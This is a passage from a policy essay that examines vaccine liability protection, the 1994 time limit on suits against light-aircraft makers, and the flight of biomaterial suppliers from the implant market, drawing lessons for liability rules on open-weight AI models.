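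A claimant can reject the result and sue the manufacturer, but the Act limits the manufacturer's liability. The manufacturer doesn't have to warn patients directly, which reverses *Davis* and *Reyes* for covered vaccines. Courts presume that a warning was adequate if it met federal requirements, and a manufacturer that followed the rules is normally safe from punitive damages. The Act also bars claims over side effects that were "unavoidable" when the vaccine was properly prepared and came with proper warnings.

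The Supreme Court settled what "unavoidable" meant in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* in 2011. Hannah Bruesewitz had developed seizures after a DTP injection in 1992, when she was six months old. The vaccine court rejected her claim, and her parents then sued, arguing that the manufacturer could have sold a safer design. The Court ruled 6–2 that the Act bars all design-defect claims against makers of the vaccines it covers. The majority reasoned that Congress had left vaccine design to regulators and had given injured people the fund in exchange. Justice Sotomayor dissented, arguing that the ruling left nobody to ensure that manufacturers improve their designs as science advances. People can still sue over a contaminated batch or a bad warning.

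After 1998, some plaintiffs tried to sue outside the Act over thimerosal, a preservative they argued was not part of the vaccine itself. These suits mostly failed, but Lederman reported in *Protection for vaccine makers* that industry representatives still complained of a chilling effect years after the Act passed.

By mid-2025 the programme had paid about $5.4 billion on roughly 12,000 successful claims and rejected a similar number. In July 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a long-standing critic of vaccines, called the programme broken and promised to fix it. A secretary can add injuries to the table by regulation, which would increase payments, but only Congress can repeal the limits on lawsuits.

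### Safety and new vaccines after the Act

Philipson and his co-authors found no evidence that vaccines became more dangerous after the threat of lawsuits receded, although prices fell. If that threat had been keeping vaccines safe, safety should have declined. They argue that where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses vaccines before sale, already requires more safety than lawsuits would have induced, liability acts like a tax that raises the price and leaves the product unchanged. However, the study could have missed a decline in safety, particularly because vaccine injuries are rare and hard to trace.

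The best evidence on new vaccines comes from Finkelstein, in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, a 2004 article in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. Amy Finkelstein studied three policies that made vaccines more profitable. One was the 1986 fund. The others were a 1991 recommendation to vaccinate all infants against hepatitis B and a 1993 decision that Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, would cover flu vaccine. She counted the clinical trials that began each year from 1983 to 1999 and estimated

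*trials*(*i*, *t*) = *a*(*i*) + *b*(*t*) + *β* × *policy*(*i*, *t*) + error

for each disease *i* in year *t*. The first term allows for lasting differences between diseases, and the second for changes that affected all vaccine research in a given year. *Policy* equals 1 once one of the three policies applies to the disease and 0 otherwise. *β* is therefore the number of extra trials a year associated with a policy, relative to diseases that no policy affected.

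The estimate was 1.2 to 1.3 extra trials a year for each affected disease, compared with about 0.5 trials a year before the policies. It barely changed when Finkelstein used different comparison groups, and trials for the affected diseases had not been growing faster than trials for the others before the policies began. After about seven years, approvals of new vaccines also rose. She found no increase in patents or animal studies. Companies that already had a vaccine on the market ran nearly all the trials in the first three years, and firms without one contributed more of the increase later. Her explanation is that companies already had workable vaccines and began testing them once the expected return improved.

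That result pools three policies, two of which worked by enlarging the market. Finkelstein's counts for the diseases the fund covered give a better idea of the liability protection's effect.

| New clinical trials a year (Finkelstein) | 1983–86 | 1996–99 |
|---|---|---|
| Pertussis | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| Diphtheria and tetanus | 0.25 | 2.75 |
| Polio | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Measles, mumps and rubella | 0.25 | 0.25 |
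| Average of 26 unaffected diseases | 0.09 | 0.6 |

In a rough comparison of the two periods, the fund's four vaccine groups had about 0.6 more trials a year than the general trend would predict, or half the pooled estimate. The whole increase came from pertussis and from diphtheria and tetanus, two groups that overlap because Finkelstein counted a trial of a combined vaccine once for each disease. Companies started 14 pertussis trials from 1988 to 1990, after only two in the previous five years. Trials for polio and MMR increased no more than those for the unaffected diseases, although these vaccines had the same protection. Removing liability seems to have helped most where lawsuits had been worst and scientists had a better product to test. In the 1990s, a purified pertussis vaccine with fewer side effects replaced the old one in the United States. The plaintiffs in Idaho had wanted a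 safer vaccine, but American children got one only after Congress had restricted suits like theirs.

Finkelstein thinks most of the research the fund encouraged was probably wasteful, since good vaccines already existed for most of the diseases and the new products mainly took sales from old ones. But she considers the waste very small compared with the value of keeping existing vaccines available.

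### Why the producers did not come back

The number of producers kept falling. Danzon and Pereira (2011), in *Vaccine Supply*, count 26 licensed manufacturers in the United States in 1967 and 12 in 2002. By then, five of the eight vaccines recommended for children had a single supplier. Many firms had left before the pertussis suits multiplied, including Dow in 1978, Pfizer in 1979 and Parke-Davis in 1981. These exits followed *Reyes* and the mid-1970s rise in insurance costs, so liability may have contributed. But many of the discontinued products were diphtheria and tetanus vaccines in very crowded markets. After the Act, Eli Lilly gave up its last vaccine in 1988, Wellcome left in 1994 and Parkedale left in 2001.

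In Danzon and Pereira's explanation, a vaccine company has to pay for trials, a factory and regulatory approval before it sells anything, but an extra dose costs little to produce. Once several companies have paid these upfront costs, each would rather cut its price than throw vaccine away, since most vaccines don't keep for long. The price can then fall too low to pay for the next factory, and companies leave until one or two remain.

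They tested this on the 241 vaccine licences granted in the United States between 1901 and 2003. Companies had given up 179 of them by the end of that period. Each direct competitor raised the yearly risk that a company would withdraw a product by about 3 per cent. Products with no competitor had less than half the risk of other products. A federal recommendation that everyone in an age group should have a vaccine, which increases demand, was associated with a 60 per cent lower risk. Coverage by the compensation programme made no significant difference.

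Liability may still have done harm, despite that last result. The risk of withdrawal was much higher after 1966, and around that time strict product liability spread through the courts, the government began buying vaccines and the FDA tightened its requirements. Danzon and Pereira could not separate the effects of these three changes. A programme that persuaded one company to stay in 1986 could also be very valuable without showing up in statistics on a century of licences.

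Government purchasing is a common alternative explanation. In the early 1980s, federal and state agencies bought 40 to 50 per cent of the doses of many childhood vaccines, and they paid much less than private doctors. The Pink Sheet reported average prices of 6.40 dollars a dose for public buyers and 12.73 for private ones. Until the 1990s, the CDC also gave its whole contract to the lowest bidder. But Danzon and Pereira found no significant effect from the amount the government bought or the price it paid, perhaps because the larger sales made up for the discount. Still, low prices generally seem to affect supply. Pharmaceutical Executive's *Price to Avoid Vaccine Shortages, Say Researchers* (2016) reports a Duke University finding that a 10 per cent higher price went with a 1 per cent lower probability of shortage.

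Flu vaccine is a useful comparison because public agencies bought less than a fifth of it. Four companies supplied the American market in 1999, but only two supplied the injected vaccine after Wyeth announced its departure in 2002. Parkedale had written off about 45 million dollars rather than bring its plant up to the FDA's standards. The compensation programme did not yet cover flu vaccine, so liability may have played a part, but the cost of meeting regulations was the immediate cause. Mergers also reduced the number of companies, although vaccines that changed owners were no more likely to be discontinued than others.

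Liability therefore explains the crisis of 1984 much better than it explains the long decline. It interrupted the supply of one vaccine and sharply raised its price, and the Act largely reversed both effects. But a company deciding whether to enter the market faced the same factory costs, regulations and small number of large buyers as before.

### What a fund for open weights would need

A similar fund for AI would help victims who cannot trace a downloaded model to its developer, because it could pay them without identifying the developer. Some families had the same difficulty tracing a vaccine to its manufacturer. In one California case over a 1965 DTP injection, nobody knew which company had made the dose, so the plaintiff sued every company that had made the vaccine at the time.

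But collecting the money would be harder. The government can count vaccine doses and tax each sale. For a closed model, the closest equivalent to a dose is a request to the developer's servers. If users send 10 billion requests a year, a levy of 0.05 cents on each would raise 5 million dollars, enough to cover the expected harm in the worked example at the lower risk level. With open weights, the publisher can count downloads, but one download may serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers. People also copy, modify and share the files. The original download is usually free, so there is no sale to tax.

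A government could instead tax the companies that sell access to open models. Some licences already require large hosts to make a separate agreement with the publisher, which suggests that officials could identify those hosts too. The tax would miss people who run a model on their own machines, including attackers who want to avoid a host's records. A tax on AI chips would reach more users, but it would cost the same whether the chip ran a dangerous model or a harmless one. Either tax could raise enough to compensate victims but, like the flat vaccine levy, would give a publisher little reason to make its model safer.

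A fee at release could vary with each model's danger. But if officials set it equal to expected harm, it would deter the solvent publisher in the worked example, just as strict liability does.

The injury table would also be hard to copy. Officials could link Guillain-Barré syndrome to swine flu vaccine because they knew who had received it and could compare their rate of illness with other people's. They would have no such records for downloaded models. Many of the harms from these models would come from deliberate crimes, whereas the vaccine fund mostly pays for side effects of a product used as intended.

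Lawmakers would also have to decide whether developers needed protection. Grey's *Removing Torts* argues for a presumption against immunity and says legislators should first establish how likely successful lawsuits are. The vaccine case shows why that is difficult. Firms withdrew in 1984 because they feared what juries might do next, even though the industry had paid very little over the previous decade. Congress could see the resulting shortage, but the loss would be harder to see if an AI developer stopped publishing weights, because existing copies would remain in use and only future models would be missing.

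Vaccines covered by the liability shield also needed safety approval before sale. In the model that Philipson and colleagues use, reducing liability can help when a regulator checks safety first but can do damage when none does. No American agency licenses AI models before release as the FDA licenses vaccines. Regulators can also approve products that turn out to be unsafe. The FDA licensed a rotavirus vaccine in 1998, and its maker withdrew it the next year after monitoring linked it to a bowel obstruction in infants, but a developer cannot withdraw published weights in the same way.

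## When liability lasts for decades: light aircraft and the 1994 time limit

A vaccine maker in the 1980s could face a claim some 20 years after an injection. Makers of light aircraft could be sued for even longer, because a well-kept plane can fly for half a century and no federal law barred claims over old planes. In 1994 Congress gave these makers a statute of repose, which bars claims once a fixed time has passed since the sale, even if the injury comes later. Publishers of open-weight models also leave products in use that they cannot recall, so a time limit might seem to suit them too.

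### Every aircraft ever sold

General aviation covers civil flying outside the commercial airlines, from weekend pilots and flight schools to business jets. Cessna, Piper and Beech made most of the small piston-engined planes. Cessna and Piper had been building aircraft since 1927 and Beech since 1932. Thousands of planes from the 1930s and 1940s were still flying, and any of them could crash and lead to a lawsuit. *Tort Reform & GARA* (Rodriguez, 2005) mentions a suit against Cessna over a 47-year-old plane.

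Lawsuits multiplied after California's highest court adopted strict product liability in 1963 and other states followed. According to *General Aviation* (2001), a review by Congress's audit agency, GAO, the industry's yearly spending on claims and legal defence rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. That is more than a fourfold increase after inflation.

Much of this money went on cases the makers won. Beech studied 203 crashes over four years and reported that federal investigators had attributed none of them to a design or manufacturing defect. The average claim was still for 10 million dollars. Beech won most of the cases but spent an average of 530,000 dollars defending each one, or more than 100 million in total. Insurers became wary, and by 1987 Piper had no outside liability cover. Cessna was paying the first 50 million dollars of its losses each year, and Beech the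 first 100 million.

Cessna stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986, but for the next eight years it still spent almost 25 million dollars a year defending lawsuits, about as much as it had once spent on research and development. Piper filed for bankruptcy in 1991. American makers shipped 17,811 general aviation aircraft in 1978, according to Stolzer (1998), in *The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994*. In 1994 they shipped 928.

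Liability for old products can also discourage a firm from improving new ones. Unison Industries made magnetos, a simple, very old ignition system, for many light aircraft. Before 1985 it was developing an electronic system that would have improved engine performance and cut maintenance costs. Unison decided not to sell the new system, partly because it feared that lawyers would use it to argue that the magnetos already in service were defective. The company launched an electronic system after the 1994 Act and told Congress it would not have made the investment without the Act. An AI developer could similarly worry about announcing a safeguard that its earlier models lacked.

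### How much of the collapse was due to liability

Cessna's chief executive said in 1994 that unlimited exposure to lawsuits was "the sole reason" the company had closed its single-engine production lines. But the timing makes it hard to blame lawsuits for the whole industry's decline. AIN's *Remembering GARA* (2024) says shipments fell from nearly 18,000 in 1979 to about 2,500 six years later. By that count, roughly nine-tenths of the fall had already happened when Cessna stopped production. Works in Progress' *Planes, claims and automobiles* (2022) says that shipments began to drop sharply in 1980, while the Justice Department found that liability insurance was still easy to get and getting cheaper into the early 1980s.

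Several other things went wrong for the makers at about the same time. Fuel prices jumped in 1979, and a deep recession followed in 1981 and 1982. Congress abolished a tax credit that had made new planes cheaper for businesses. The makers had built so many planes in the 1970s that buyers could find a good used one for a fraction of the price of a new one. The number of student pilots fell from about 150,000 in 1980 to 96,000 in 1994. A former president of AOPA, the main American pilots' association, wrote in 1988 that lawsuits were only a symptom, and blamed bad business decisions and "some lousy products".

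Other expensive, fuel-hungry hobbies declined as well. Spending on private boats fell by 66 per cent between 1979 and 1982, and shipments of recreational vehicles fell by 75 per cent between 1978 and 1980. Light aircraft shipments had also fallen sharply before strict liability existed, from 35,000 in 1946 to under 3,000 in 1952, after a post-war boom in government-funded flying lessons ended.

The best-known figure on the other side is the makers' 1987 estimate that liability cost them $70,000 to $100,000 for each plane they built. This figure is misleading because most claims concerned planes sold years earlier. Works in Progress gives the example of a maker with 50,000 planes in service whose sales fall from 5,000 a year to 500. Its total liability hardly changes, but its liability per new plane rises about tenfold.

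An insurance manager quoted by Stolzer compared premiums of 24 million dollars on 14,000 new aircraft in 1979 with 200 million on about 950 in 1993. Premiums per aircraft rose more than 120 times, from about 1,700 dollars to 210,000. Total premiums rose only about eightfold, and the rest of the increase came from the fall in deliveries. That fall therefore helped raise the liability cost per aircraft, which people used to explain why deliveries had collapsed.

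The makers also could not have passed all of this cost on to buyers. The average new single-engine piston plane sold for nearly 112,000 dollars in 1990, so a liability cost of 70,000 to 100,000 dollars would have left at most 42,000 to pay for the plane itself. Stolzer's article also gives a more plausible estimate, that liability insurance added about 30 per cent to the cost of a typical training plane.

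Claims over old planes can affect a maker's decision to build new ones. They can use up the cash the firm needs for its factory and scare off its lenders, and they give the firm a good idea of how courts will treat the planes it sells next. In principle, only the claims that a new plane might cause should count, because the maker owes the money on old claims whether or not it builds another plane.

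Liability probably did more to prevent a recovery than to start the decline. By 1985, boat sales had recovered, though they later fell again. Aircraft sales had not recovered, and the industry's legal costs were rising fast. From 1989 to 1992, Americans registered more new single-engine planes built from kits than traditional factory-built ones. This fits the theory that liability had made factory-built planes too expensive, since a buyer who assembles a plane from a kit has less chance of suing the kit's maker. But kits would have appealed to people on a budget anyway.

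### What the 1994 Act says

In August 1994, the U.S. Congress passed the *General Aviation Revitalization Act*. The Act covers aircraft certified to carry fewer than 20 passengers that were not flying a scheduled service at the time of the accident. If the accident happens more than 18 years after the maker delivered the aircraft to its first buyer or to a dealer, people generally cannot sue the maker for deaths, injuries or damage. The Act overrides any state law that would allow a later suit. An earlier House version set limits of 15 years for piston-engined planes, 18 for turboprops and 22 for jets.

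Each new part has its own 18-year limit. Suppose a mechanic fits a new fuel pump to a 1980 plane in 2005, and the pump fails in 2015 and causes a crash. The victims can sue the pump's maker because the pump was ten years old, but they cannot sue over the plane's original wing.

The 18-year limit does not apply in four situations:

- The maker knowingly misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), or withheld safety information that it had to provide, and this is causally related to the harm.
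- The victim was a passenger travelling to receive treatment for a medical or other emergency.
- The victim was not aboard the aircraft.
- The claim relies on a written warranty.

If a 30-year-old plane with a defective tail crashes into a house, the family in the house can still sue the maker, but the pilot's family normally cannot. Rodriguez explains that Congress made this distinction because pilots, unlike people on the ground, were giving up their rights voluntarily. Pilots were the people most likely to die in a crash, but they also bought the planes. According to one figure given to Congress, 92 per cent of them supported the Act, and AOPA later testified that its members had backed it to reduce the industry's liability burden.

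The concealment exception protects victims of a defect that the maker hid. In 1998, part of the tail rotor failed on a Bell helicopter built in 1976, and the crash killed four people. Bell had asked the FAA to allow less frequent maintenance of that part without disclosing at least five military crashes attributed to it. A California appeals court allowed the suit to go ahead.

Congress also relied on the FAA to find defects. The agency approves each design, requires yearly inspections, and can ground every plane of a given type. Supporters of the Act argued that under this system a defect would nearly always show up within 18 years. Critics cited the Beech V-tail Bonanza, whose tail had a history of breaking up in flight. Beech denied the problem for more than 25 years. Rodriguez thinks the concealment exception would probably have let the victims of those crashes sue, but an honest maker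 that failed to notice such a defect would have been protected from suits after 18 years.

### What happened to the industry

One insurer estimated that the Act immediately ended most liability for about 60 per cent of the general aviation fleet. More planes passed the limit every year, and hardly any newer planes replaced them because the makers had built so few in the 1980s. In January 1995 AOPA reported a forecast that the number of planes for which makers could still face these claims would fall from nearly 95,000 to 26,000 in six years. One large maker told GAO that it had about 80 open lawsuits in 2001, down from around 900 in the early 1980s.

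Cessna resumed production, as it had promised to do if Congress passed the Act. It announced a new factory in December 1994 and opened it in Kansas in July 1996. Piper emerged from bankruptcy in 1995. Piston-engined shipments nearly quadrupled, and shipments of all general aviation aircraft tripled to 2,816 in 2000, but that was still only 16 per cent of the 1978 figure. According to Aviation Consumer, Cessna alone had promised more than 2,000 new piston planes a year. By 2001 Cessna had shipped about 3,000 since reopening its production lines.

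The average price of a new piston plane rose from $162,000 in 1994 to $220,000 in 1999, an increase of 25 per cent after inflation. Makers said this was partly because they were selling more advanced models, and Cessna's general counsel said that a 1997 Cessna 172 cost $3,000 less in real terms than the 1986 version. But Cessna told a Senate committee in 1997 that its liability insurance costs had not fallen. In the vaccine case, by contrast, prices fell by about half as lawsuits declined.

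New companies also entered the market. The best known is Cirrus, which started out selling kits and delivered its first factory-built plane, the SR20, in 1999. The Act gave Cirrus very little immediate relief because it had almost no old planes in service, and the limit would not protect it from claims over its first SR20 until 2017. Cirrus did benefit from knowing that its liability for each plane would eventually end, but much less than Cessna benefited from relief on planes it had already sold. If claims over old planes had been the industry's only problem, new firms like Cirrus should have done well in the 1980s, when their established competitors were struggling. Few did, which suggests that weak demand or fear of lawsuits over new planes was also holding them back.

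GAO asked six experts what had caused the recovery in manufacturing, and they rated the Act the most important factor. Two of the six came from AOPA and the manufacturers' trade association, which had both supported the Act. The experts also credited the strong economy of the 1990s and a new system that let companies buy shares in a business jet. Neither easily explains why Cessna reopened a piston production line when it did, so the Act was probably a major reason for that decision, though it clearly did not restore the market of the 1970s.

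### Accidents after makers' liability ended

Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, estimated that the end of the maker's liability reduced a plane's probability of having an accident by 13.6 per cent. If the threat of lawsuits had been keeping old planes safe, accidents should have increased instead.

Liability's effect on customers is normally hard to separate from its effect on manufacturers, because both groups respond when the law changes. The 1994 Act made this easier because manufacturers had designed and sold the older planes decades before. They could do little to change those planes, so only the owners and pilots could respond.

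A working paper that Helland and Tabarrok (2008) circulated under the same title describes the method. They combined the federal aircraft register with accident records from 1982 to 2003, which gave them more than 210,000 aircraft. From these they drew a sample of 20,000, in which about 0.7 per cent of planes had an accident in a typical year after weighting. In simplified form, they estimated

*risk*(*i*, *t*) = *f*(*age*) + *a* × *over18*(*i*, *t*) + *c* × *over18*(*i*, *t*) × *after1994*(*t*) + controls

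for each plane *i* in year *t*. The first term allows risk to change gradually as a plane gets older, and *a* captures anything that had always been different about planes over 18. The controls account for the model, the year it was built and changes that affected all planes in a given year. That leaves *c* as the change in risk for planes over 18 once the Act had ended the maker's liability for them.

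In this earlier version, the fall was about 11 per cent. Helland and Tabarrok then looked only at the years after 1994 and at models with planes turning 18 in that period, and found a fall of nearly 12 per cent as planes crossed the limit. When they ran the analysis as if Congress had passed the law in 1987, the effect disappeared. They also compared 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes directly and found a drop of about 15 per cent, but with so few planes the result was not statistically significant.

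Their explanation is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the damage. Owners who could no longer sue the maker had more to lose from an accident, so they became more careful. Helland and Tabarrok found that owners retired more of their older planes and flew much less at night, although the survey behind these results covered only two years after the Act.

To measure other precautions, the researchers needed a sample of ordinary flights, but they had detailed records only for planes that had crashed. They therefore looked at accidents that investigators had blamed entirely on the weather, assuming these could happen to careful and careless pilots alike. In this group, pilots of planes no longer covered by manufacturer liability were more likely to have worn seat belts, filed a flight plan and had the plane inspected within the past year.

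The explanation has some weak points. Pilots already have a strong reason to avoid fatal crashes, and the 2008 paper found a fall only in minor accidents. Helland and Tabarrok expected that pattern, but a minor accident also gives an owner less to sue over. They considered the estimated fall, almost 100 per cent, too large to be believable. Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*, Tabarrok's summary of the published version, reports a decline in both minor and major accidents that involved no mechanical failure. That fits better with pilots flying more carefully.

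Some of the improvement may also have come from greater liability for other aviation businesses. Rodriguez reports that after the Act, plaintiffs' lawyers turned to maintenance shops and firms that rented out planes or trained pilots, and that insurance rates tripled for some of these businesses. Mechanics who became the main targets of lawsuits had good reason to inspect old planes more thoroughly. If they did, the Act would have made flying safer partly by moving liability to people better placed to prevent accidents.

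The study also cannot show whether makers took less care over planes they designed after 1994, because the planes in it were already old when their makers' liability ended. Helland and Tabarrok warn against applying the result too widely, because aviation is heavily regulated and pilots have a lot of information about safety.

Liability may also have affected safety by ageing the fleet. In *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, Nelson and Drews (2008) argue that liability made new planes so expensive that people kept flying old ones, and that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 per cent between 1981 and 2000. They attribute the whole 90 per cent fall in sales to liability. If fuel prices, the recession and the supply of used planes caused much of that fall, liability caused only part of the extra accidents.

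### What a time limit would do for AI developers

A time limit gives the most immediate help to firms with many old products still in use. Suppose a developer has published the weights of one model a year for ten years, and each model carries an expected liability of 1 million dollars a year, so the developer faces 10 million dollars a year. A five-year limit, which one piece of model legislation proposes for open weights, would cut this to 5 million at once. A start-up publishing its first model would still face 1 million. Meta, which has published several generations of Llama models, would therefore get more immediate relief than a newcomer such as Reflection AI.

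The limit would also affect decisions about new models, where it could help newcomers as much as established firms. The benefit depends on how long a model stays dangerous. The table shows how much a developer would need to set aside at release to meet all the expected claims from a single model, assuming 7 per cent interest and, as before, an expected liability of 1 million dollars in the first year.

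| Money needed at release (millions of dollars) | No limit | 18-year limit | 5-year limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger stays the same every year | 14.3 | 10.1 | 4.1 |
| Danger halves every year | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.7 |

If the danger never fades, an 18-year limit reduces the cost of a new release by about 30 per cent and a five-year limit by about 70 per cent. If the danger halves every year, neither limit makes much difference. The danger from a model's hacking ability may fade quickly, because attackers will move on to newer models and defenders will fix the weaknesses that the old one can find. A model that makes convincing fake voices could stay useful to fraudsters for much longer. The danger could even grow if someone discovers a better way to fine-tune old weights.

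The case for the aircraft limit also depended on FAA oversight. By the time a plane was 18 years old, it should have been through 18 annual inspections, and its maker had a legal duty to report safety problems throughout. Nobody inspects downloaded copies of a model every year. An exception to a time limit for developers that hide dangers from a regulator would have little effect unless the law first required them to report those dangers.

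Owners and pilots could respond to the Act by taking more care because they controlled the plane and were usually in it when it crashed. Some users of open-weight models are in a similar position. A company that uses a downloaded model to manage its own warehouse might test it more thoroughly if it could not sue the publisher for its losses. But someone who uses a model to attack a hospital does not bear the patients' injuries, so taking away the patients' right to sue the publisher would not make the attacker more careful. The patients did not choose the model and cannot make it safer.

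The 1994 Act still let people on the ground sue, however old the plane was. An AI law that followed it closely would let the hospital's patients sue, along with anyone else harmed by a model they had not chosen to use. It would protect publishers from their own users' claims over old models, but not from the claims most likely to follow a catastrophe. A limit that also covered outsiders would give publishers much more relief, but it would take away rights that Congress deliberately preserved in 1994, and the aviation evidence gives no reason to expect fewer accidents as a result.

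## Suppliers who earn little from a risky use: materials for medical implants

Unlike Lederle and Cessna, some companies have been sued over products that earned them very little. Around 1990, American patients began to sue chemical companies over jaw implants that another firm had designed, tested and sold. DuPont, the main target, had supplied a few cents' worth of plastic for each implant. It won every case that went to trial, but it and several other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants of any kind. Galasso and Luo found in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022) that this harmed the invention of new implants much more than the chemical companies' own research.

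### Why a supplier leaves

The draft that Galasso and Luo (2019) circulated under the same title explains the supplier's decision with a simple model. One company sells the same material to implant makers and to many other industries. Production costs it nothing extra. Each implant maker needs one unit, and the keenest of them would pay a price of 1. If the company charges *p*, a fraction 1 − *p* of the implant makers buy. Each unit they buy also costs the company an average of *l* in damages and legal fees, so its profit from implants is

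(*p* − *l*) × (1 − *p*)

The most profitable price is (1 + *l*)/2. Without liability, the company charges 0.5, sells to half the implant makers and earns 0.25. If *l* is 0.4, it charges 0.7, sells to 30 per cent of them and earns 0.09. Once *l* reaches 1, the company stops selling for implants, because no price that an implant maker would pay would earn it a profit.

A supplier that stops selling to implant makers still sells to other industries. If those industries are much larger, it has almost as much reason as before to develop better materials. The implant makers have lost a material they need, so they have less reason to develop new devices, even if nobody has sued them.

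Real suppliers may leave sooner than the model predicts. They often can't charge implant makers a higher price, because an implant maker could buy the same material from a wholesaler. A supplier with a large business elsewhere is also a more attractive target for lawsuits, since it can pay a large award.

### Five cents of Teflon

For about 30 years, large chemical companies had a policy of letting medical firms buy their materials. DuPont told implant makers that it did not make its materials for medical use and that the implant makers must rely on their own medical judgment. Courts generally did not hold a supplier liable for the finished product unless its material was itself defective or it had helped design the product. In a 1994 case against DuPont, a federal appeals court reasoned that a duty to warn patients would force a supplier to retain an expert in every customer's line of business.

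Vitek was the leading American maker of implants for the jaw joint. Its product, which contained DuPont's Teflon, won FDA approval in 1983 and became popular with surgeons. Several years later, surgeons noticed that the implants were breaking up and that patients were losing bone. Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. Patients and their spouses, 1,605 people in all, then filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont.

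Galasso and Luo put DuPont's costs at more than 40 million dollars over ten years, and its total revenue from the jaw implants at a few thousand dollars. The House Judiciary Committee's *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998* (1998), a report on the bill that later protected suppliers, gives lower figures of several million dollars in legal costs and less than 100 dollars in sales. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, so DuPont would have had to supply material for 800 million implants to take in 40 million dollars.

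Women with silicone breast implants were suing at about the same time. Dow Corning, a leading manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1995. Plaintiffs also sued its parent companies and other silicone suppliers, including General Electric.

Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped supplying makers of permanent implants in 1992. In January 1993, DuPont told its customers that it would phase out these sales within about a year, citing "unpredictable and excessive costs". It would still sell for temporary implants, but only under a special contract, and its policy for other medical devices did not change. In an industry survey, about 60 per cent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, citing fear of lawsuits as their main reason. Many of the rest wanted the customer to promise to cover their legal losses and to prove in advance that it had the insurance or assets to do so. According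 to an executive at the device maker Medtronic, some chip manufacturers also refused to sell chips for implants.

Suppliers lost very little business by leaving the implant market. The House Judiciary Committee noted that permanent implants used about 0.002 per cent as much polyester yarn as other markets did. But implant makers could not easily replace the materials, because a new one might require redesigning a device, testing it again and returning to the FDA. Some stockpiled what they could find. At a Senate hearing in 1994, the president of Meadox Medicals asked how her company could spare scarce material for research when surgeons needed it to save patients.

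### Fewer new implants

To measure the effect on invention, Galasso and Luo collected 46,645 American medical device patents with application dates from 1985 to 1995. The patent office sorts patents into narrow technical classes. The researchers used a computer program to identify implant patents by searching for the names of devices and for words such as "implantable" and "prosthesis". They treated a class as an implant class if at least 80 per cent of its patents concerned implants. About a tenth of the 2,696 classes qualified, and the rest served as the comparison group. The researchers left out jaw and breast implants, because those products' own failures could have discouraged inventors. Then, much as Finkelstein had done for vaccines, they measured how far patenting in implant classes fell behind patenting in the other classes from 1990 onwards.

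Implant classes would have averaged 1.54 patents a year each if they had kept pace with the other classes. The estimated shortfall was 0.56, or 36 per cent. The two groups had followed similar trends before 1990. The gap then widened as more suppliers left, and by 1995 it was about four times as large as in 1990.

The shortfall in implant patents might also have arisen because patients became afraid of implants in general, or because implant makers worried about being sued themselves. Foreign companies selling implants in the United States faced the same patients and courts, but they could more easily buy materials from suppliers outside the country. Their implant patents fell behind by only about 0.1 a year per class, while those of American companies fell behind by about 0.34 more than that. Hospital records also showed no significant drop in implant operations. These checks make the loss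 of suppliers a convincing explanation for much of the shortfall, though perhaps not all of it.

The researchers found a similar pattern in applications to the FDA for the highest-risk devices. Their preferred estimate was a fall of about 50 per cent, but it was too imprecise to distinguish from 36 per cent. Firms of every size patented fewer implants. The decline was smallest, about 18 per cent, among the six largest patent holders, perhaps because they could offer suppliers better insurance. The patents that other inventors cited most often also became scarcer, so the industry lost some of its best ideas as well as marginal ones.

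To see whether suppliers cut their own research, Galasso and Luo compared patents on the affected polymers with other chemical patents. They found no significant change, either across the industry or at DuPont, though their closest comparison is too imprecise to rule out a fall of up to about a fifth. The result fits the model, because implants were a tiny part of the market for these materials.

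They also roughly estimated that the missing implants cost patients, hospitals and manufacturers at least $4.1 billion a year. That figure mostly leaves out the injuries the missing implants would have caused, and some of those implants might have failed as badly as Vitek's.

### A quicker way out of court

In August 1998, the U.S. Congress passed the *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act*. Congress acknowledged in the Act that courts had very rarely held suppliers liable, but that suppliers were leaving the implant market anyway, partly because of the cost of litigation. The Act therefore reduced suppliers' legal costs more than it changed who won these cases.

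Under the Act, a supplier of materials or parts is liable for an implant only if it made the implant, sold it, or delivered something that did not match the contract or the agreed specifications. The supplier can ask the judge to dismiss a suit at the outset, and the judge normally decides from written statements, before the plaintiff can demand documents or question witnesses. The plaintiff must usually sue the implant's manufacturer too. Congress excluded claims over the silicone in gel breast implants, which were still being litigated.

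A careless supplier can still have to pay. After the final judgment in a case against the manufacturer, the court can bring the supplier back if the evidence shows that the supplier's negligence caused the harm. If the victim asks for this, the court must also find that the other defendants are unlikely to pay in full. This may help victims little when the manufacturer is bankrupt, as Vitek was, because the case against it may never reach a judgment. The House Judiciary Committee answered this objection by saying that one company's bankruptcy does not create a duty for another.

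Campillo and Costello (2000) reported a case suggesting that implant makers could invoke the Act on behalf of their suppliers. By 2016, defendants had relied on it in five cases, and the supplier had won each time.

American companies' implant patents began to recover soon after 1998. Within four or five years, the gap between them and other device patents had returned to its pre-1990 size. The gap did not shrink further, which suggests that inventors had abandoned the missing work rather than postponed it. Galasso and Luo treat the recovery as only suggestive evidence of the Act's effect, since implant makers had also been looking for new materials and offering suppliers better protection.

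### When patients sue the device maker

*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo 2026) examines lawsuits against the companies that make medical devices. The working paper of the same title (Galasso and Luo 2024) covers 45 leading companies from 1995 to 2020. Federal courts often group suits over the same product before one judge. The researchers found 37 such groups, containing more than 215,000 suits against 16 of the companies. The suits concerned only 28 of the 2,089 product categories in which the companies operated.

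They compared each company's chance of applying to the FDA with a new product in years with and without active litigation. In the categories that led to lawsuits, the chance was 37 per cent in a year without litigation and fell by about 15 percentage points during litigation, a relative drop of roughly 40 per cent. It recovered by about the second year after the litigation ended. A typical case lasted about seven years.

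| Who and where | Change in the yearly chance of a new application (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Defendant, in the litigated category | −15 |
| Other companies, in the same category | −6 |
| Defendant, in the most similar categories | −2 (not significant) |
| Defendant, in more distant categories of the same medical specialty | +5 |
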